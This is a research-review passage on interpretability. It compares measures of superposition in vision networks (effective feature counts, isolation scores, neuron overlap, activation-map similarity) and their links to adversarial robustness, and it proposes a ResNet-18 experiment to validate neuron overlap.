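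The test should also include crops from lower activation intervals. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, point out that two concepts can have the same top images even if their strengths are unrelated on all other images. If the ratio of observed to chance overlap is about the same across several values of k and several intervals, the choice of cut-off can't explain the overlap. If the ratio rises at lower activations, the top crops missed some of the overlap. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network then shows whether those lower activations contain more than default responses.

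Labels for lower intervals are expensive, and mistakes in them matter more. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found that paid online workers gave the wrong label about 13% of the time. If a feature appears in 1% of images, that error rate produces about 15 false positives for every true positive. They reduced the errors by combining several ratings of each image. They also cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 30 by sampling more often from images where the neuron was active and a cheap model detected the feature, then reweighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

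Finally, a study should report how the overlap is distributed over all pairs, which can show whether a few pairs account for a high mean. In the list with five dog breeds, the extra sharing between breeds raises the mean from 0.78 to 1.37 neurons, but the median stays at 1. If most pairs shared more neurons than expected, the median would rise too. The study should also name the pairs with the highest overlap, so that readers can see whether the features are related, like two dog breeds, or unrelated, like lipstick and boars.

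## Whether other measures of superposition agree

Several recent studies measure superposition, or something close to it, without responsive sets. If neuron overlap is a good indicator of superposition, it should rise and fall with these other measures, at least when those measures work properly.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer uses from the activations of an SAE. They run many inputs through the network and the SAE, then add up each SAE unit's activations. Unit i's share of the total is

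p(i) = (sum of unit i's activations) / (sum of all units' activations)

The number of effective features, F, is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ p(i) ln p(i))

They measure superposition as F/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer. In a convolutional layer, they treat every position on the activation maps as a separate sample.

Taking the exponential turns the entropy into a count. If four SAE units have equal shares, F is 4. If the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.21 nats and F is 3.36, because the two weaker units contribute less. In a layer of two neurons, F/N would be 2 in the first case and 1.68 in the second. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons needed to carry these features without interference, so a ratio above 1 means superposition.

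Giving rare features less weight can hide superposition. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons stores 200 features. Fifty of the features split 90% of the total activation equally, and the other 150 split the remaining 10% equally. F is then about 77 and the ratio is 0.77, although the layer stores twice as many features as it has neurons. In the toy models, rare features were the most likely to be in superposition, and F gives these the least weight.

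Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models, each of which represented 20 features with 5 neurons. They calculated superposition first from the weights, which contain every feature's direction, and then from an SAE trained only on the activations. The two results had a correlation of 0.94. When applied to the SAE's weights, Elhage and colleagues' sum of squared weights, divided by the number of dimensions, gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of between 1 and 4.

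This correlation shows that F/N ranks toy models well, but it doesn't show that a value of 2 means a model has exactly twice as many features as neurons. Because F also depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary, Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks measured with the same settings.

They also tried tasks in which superposition shouldn't help, because the features are active on most inputs. When they reduced the number of dimensions in small transformers that sort or reverse short sequences, F/N rose to about 1 and stopped there. With even fewer dimensions, the models failed at the task. This is reassuring because it shows that the measure doesn't find superposition everywhere.

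However, F/N need not follow neuron overlap. Rotating the activations can change the overlap, but it leaves F unchanged if the SAE's directions rotate with them.

The two may even move in opposite directions. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, so a network has to store each feature in several neurons to keep it available. Marshall and Kirchner found in 2024 that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues found that it reduces F by up to half in small networks. They suggest that the extra copies leave room for fewer features.

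For example, suppose 12 neurons store 12 features, one per neuron. F is 12, and no two features share a neuron. If dropout leaves six features, each stored in four randomly chosen neurons, F falls to 6, but two features share 4 · 4 / 12 = 1.33 neurons on average. The two findings about dropout come from separate studies, so someone still needs to measure both changes in the same network.

### Comparing the activation maps of neurons

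In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) study convolutional networks small enough for phones and other low-power devices. They compare two neurons' activation maps by scaling each map to length 1 and taking the dot product. The result is 0 when the maps are orthogonal and 1 when they have the same pattern. They interpret high values as interference.

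The dot product measure treats each channel as a feature, so it compares neurons, whereas an overlap score compares features. If two neurons both respond only to fur, their dot product is 1, even though no two features share a neuron. If one neuron responds to fur and wheels, and another to grass and sky, their dot product is 0 on images that show one feature at a time, even though fur and wheels share their only neuron.

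Their other measure is the accuracy a network loses when it uses an activation function that discourages superposition. This function, SoLU (softmax linear unit), multiplies each neuron's value x by exp(x) divided by the sum of the exponentials over all the neurons in the layer. In a layer of four neurons, a feature with a value of 4 on one neuron and 0 on the others keeps 95% of its value, while a feature with a value of 1 on all four keeps only 25%. Layer normalisation then rescales all the neurons' values together.

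Hollard and colleagues built several types of network from the same template, changing only the repeated blocks. They trained each type with and without SoLU on CIFAR-10. They also varied whether the blocks used batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron using a batch of images, or layer normalisation, which rescales all the neurons together for each image.

| Type of block | Normalisation | Accuracy lost with SoLU |
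|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck (MobileNetV2 and V3) | batch | nearly 50% |
| Inverted bottleneck | layer | 17% |
| Sandglass (MobileNeXt) | batch | 42% |
| Sandglass | layer | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | batch | 6% |
| ConvNeXt | layer | 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that the networks that lost a lot of accuracy depend on interference. The dot products only partly support this. In MobileNeXt with batch normalisation, the neurons had similar maps in more than half of the layers, as expected. But MobileNetV3, which lost nearly half its accuracy, had mostly orthogonal maps, and so did ConvNeXt, which lost almost nothing.

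The accuracy loss may also have little to do with superposition. SoLU weakens any feature that is spread over many neurons, including features at right angles to each other. Replacing batch normalisation with layer normalisation also reduced the accuracy loss tenfold in the same type of block. Hollard and colleagues take this to mean that batch normalisation increases interference, but SoLU may simply train badly in combination with it. Measuring feature overlap in the two versions of MobileNeXt, both without SoLU, would help to decide between these explanations.

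### Neurons that recur in other models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* instead looks for neurons that appear in more than one model. The researchers ran 50,000 generated images through two independently trained vision transformers and correlated the activations of every inner MLP unit in one with those of every inner MLP unit in the other. They call two neurons a match if each is the other's most correlated unit.

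In vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share falls by 60%. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number didn't rise consistently with size.

To see whether the matched neurons respond to one feature each, the researchers showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and the neuron's activation maps. In OpenCLIP, a family of models similar to CLIP, the fraction of neurons that GPT-5.4 judged to respond to a single feature rose with model size for matched neurons and fell for unmatched ones. Relying on top images could make all the fractions too high, but it wouldn't obviously create opposite trends.

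The study explains these trends with an isolation score, which measures how well a feature can be read from a single neuron. For feature r and neuron j, the score is

s(r, j) = (variance that r adds to j's activation) / (variance from all other features + noise)

A feature's isolation score, s(r), is the highest ratio, over all neurons, of the variance the feature adds to the variance everything else adds. If fur adds 9 to a neuron's variance, wheels add 2 and noise adds 1, then the ratio on this neuron is 9/3 = 3 for fur and 2/10 = 0.2 for wheels. Two features can't both have ratios above 1 on the same neuron, because each would have to add more variance than the other. Each feature with an isolation score above 1 therefore has its own neuron, where it adds more than half the variance.

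In the theory, a network divides a fixed amount of isolation among its features. The total is proportional to N, and giving feature r a score of s(r) is worth w(r) · ln(1 + s(r)), where w(r) is the feature's importance. The logarithm makes further isolation less and less valuable: raising a score from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to it, but raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09. If importance falls with a feature's rank r as r to the power −β, the best division is

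s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for all others

The cut-off r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β values from 2 down to about 1.4. As the network grows, more features get their own neurons and the most important ones become cleaner, but the number of features that remain mixed grows faster.

When more features share each neuron, total overlap rises and isolation should fall. But a feature's isolation score depends only on its best neuron. If fur has one neuron that it doesn't share and 39 that it shares with wheels, it can have a high isolation score and still overlap almost completely with wheels. Isolation can also be low when no pair of features shares much. If ten features contribute equally to a neuron, each scores at most 1/9 there, even if no two of them share any other neuron.

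The researchers did not measure isolation scores in trained networks, but doing so would be fairly easy for labelled features. If features are uncorrelated, a feature's score on one neuron equals c²/(1 − c²), where c is the correlation between the feature's strength and the neuron's activation. In the example, fur explains 9/12 of the variance, so c² is 0.75 and the score is 3, as before. A researcher therefore needs labels only for that feature, not for the others the neuron responds to.

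### The measures on five small layers

We can also test these measures on the layers used earlier to test neuron overlap, because we know all their features and directions. The table adds two layers that are possible after a ReLU. In one, five features each have their own neuron, and in the other, ten features each activate a different pair of five neurons. For every layer, we assume that each image shows one feature, all features are equally common, there is no noise, and the SAE finds every feature. The Jaccard index uses high activations only.

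| Layer | F/N | Isolation score | Average dot product between neurons | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five features, one neuron each | 1 | unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| Ten features on pairs of neurons | 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Rotated pair | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | only one neuron | 0 |
| Pentagon | 2.5 | 0.35 to 0.67 | 0 | 0.10 |

F/N gives the correct number of features per dimension in all five layers, though assuming a perfect SAE makes this easy. The dot product between neurons is 0 for the pentagon, the most crowded layer. The isolation score is the same for the rotated and antipodal pairs, although only the antipodal pair is in superposition. The Jaccard index, as before, is highest for the rotated pair.

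All four measures agree on the two layers without negative activations. Going from one neuron per feature to pairs of neurons doubles F/N, lowers isolation and raises the other two. Overlap may therefore track superposition after a ReLU, even though it fails to elsewhere. The dropout example also has no negative activations, however, which is a reason not to rely on this.

### Adversarial robustness as a test case

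An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could be one cause of these errors. If a feature has an inner product of 0.05 with each of 100 others, an attacker who raises each of the others by 0.1 changes the first feature's reading by 100 · 0.05 · 0.1 = 0.5. Ordinary images rarely activate so many interfering features at once, but an attacker can choose a change that does.

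Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify such images correctly, should then reduce superposition. Three groups have examined the connection, each with a different measure, so this prediction is a useful test of whether the measures agree.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, supported the prediction with toy models that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. As features became sparser, the models stored more features per dimension and became easier to attack, apart from a dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. The resulting models were often more robust than expected from this number, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

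For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis had to use an indirect measure. They trained SAEs that could use only 8, 16 or 32 units at a time, and compared how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the activations of networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The SAEs made smaller errors on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis argue that this indicates less superposition, because crowded features are harder to reconstruct, and say they know of no other explanation.

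Adversarial training may instead confine the activations to fewer dimensions. This would make them easier to reconstruct from a few units without making the features less crowded. It could even increase interference, since the same features would share fewer dimensions.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that fewer dimensions have this effect. They trained vision transformers on small photographs and measured interference between classes directly. A classifier's last step multiplies the activations by one list of weights per class. These lists serve as known feature directions, and the cosine similarity between two of them shows how much the two classes interfere.

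They changed the amount of superposition by inserting a narrow layer before this last step. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, average interference was 0.12 with ten dimensions and 0.61 with two. An attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", though neither class was related to the attack. The correlation between interference and these side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. Six dimensions then held most of the variation, down from 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

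Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks but isn't necessary. In a synthetic task where every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. However, they didn't test how adversarial training changes the features, so their results don't show that robust networks have less superposition.

Bereska and colleagues tested this and found that adversarial training could raise or lower F. With two classes of simple images, such as handwritten digits, it as much as doubled F. With ten classes, it often reduced F, by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain effective features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones.

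### Why the trends differ

Reconstruction error depends on how well a few units can describe each image, while F depends on how many units are used over the whole dataset. The results for ResNet-18 may therefore be compatible, even though Gorton and Lewis report less superposition and Bereska and colleagues report more effective features in the deep layers. Suppose one network uses 100 features and another uses 400, with eight active on each image in both. An SAE that can use eight units at a time could reconstruct either network's activations perfectly, but if all features were used equally, F would be 100 for the first network and 400 for the second.

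An increase in F doesn't necessarily mean more superposition either. If F rises from 20 to 40 in a layer of 512 neurons, every feature could still have its own neuron. Bereska and colleagues mostly report the effects of adversarial training as ratios to the original F, which don't show whether F exceeded N. The increases occurred mainly in wide networks with easy tasks, which had the most room for extra features without interference.

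The difference may also be partly due to the tasks, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training increases the number of features on easier tasks but reduces it on harder ones, so we would expect a reduction for a network of the same size on ImageNet. The two studies may therefore agree more than their main results suggest.

Activation scaling could also affect F. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations before training the SAEs, a step that Bereska and colleagues don't describe. Doubling all activations makes the squared reconstruction error four times larger but only doubles the SAE's penalty on activity. The penalty then matters less relative to the error, and more units can stay active. Without rescaling, F could change if adversarial training changes the size of the activations, even when the features stay the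 same.

None of these results shows how adversarial training affects neuron overlap. It could reduce interference by moving feature directions apart, which would probably lower overlap in a ReLU layer. It could also raise overlap by spreading each feature over more neurons as a safeguard, as dropout seems to do.

### Scoring the same features with every measure

To validate neuron overlap, researchers need to apply it and the other measures to the same features in the same network. Bereska and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind, applying two measures to 100 toy models. Adding neuron overlap would be easy, preferably using the version of the toy model with a ReLU on the neurons, where arbitrary rotations are less of a problem.

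ResNet-18 offers a convenient next step. As Stevinson and colleagues point out, its last step reads 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions. The classes have labels and known weights, so most of the comparison doesn't require an SAE:

1. Use the ResNet-18 networks that Gorton and Lewis studied, which differ in the amount of adversarial training.
2. Find each class's responsive set among the 512 neurons with the mean rule, and count the shared neurons for every pair of classes.
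3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the weights of each pair, and the isolation score of each class.
4. Train an SAE with the same settings on each network's activations, rescaled to the same spread, and calculate F/N and the reconstruction error.
5. Repeat all the measurements after a random rotation of the activations, rotating the class weights and the SAE's directions with them.

Within one network, the main question is whether pairs of classes with more similar weights share more neurons than predicted by a null model that fixes the set sizes and the number of features for each neuron. Researchers should match the pairs on visual similarity. The class weights show how the network uses neurons to score each class, which may differ from how images of that class activate the neurons. Comparing the average activations for each pair of classes as well would reveal such a difference.

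If average overlap and F/N both follow superposition, they should rise and fall together across networks. A handful of networks is too few to establish this, so the researchers would need to train several copies at each level of robustness. The rotation is a control because it leaves cosine similarity, F and reconstruction error unchanged but can change overlap and isolation. If overlap predicts cosine similarity well before the rotation and poorly after it, its usefulness depends on features lining up with neurons. If it predicts cosine similarity poorly even before the rotation, it shouldn't be used as a substitute for measuring interference.
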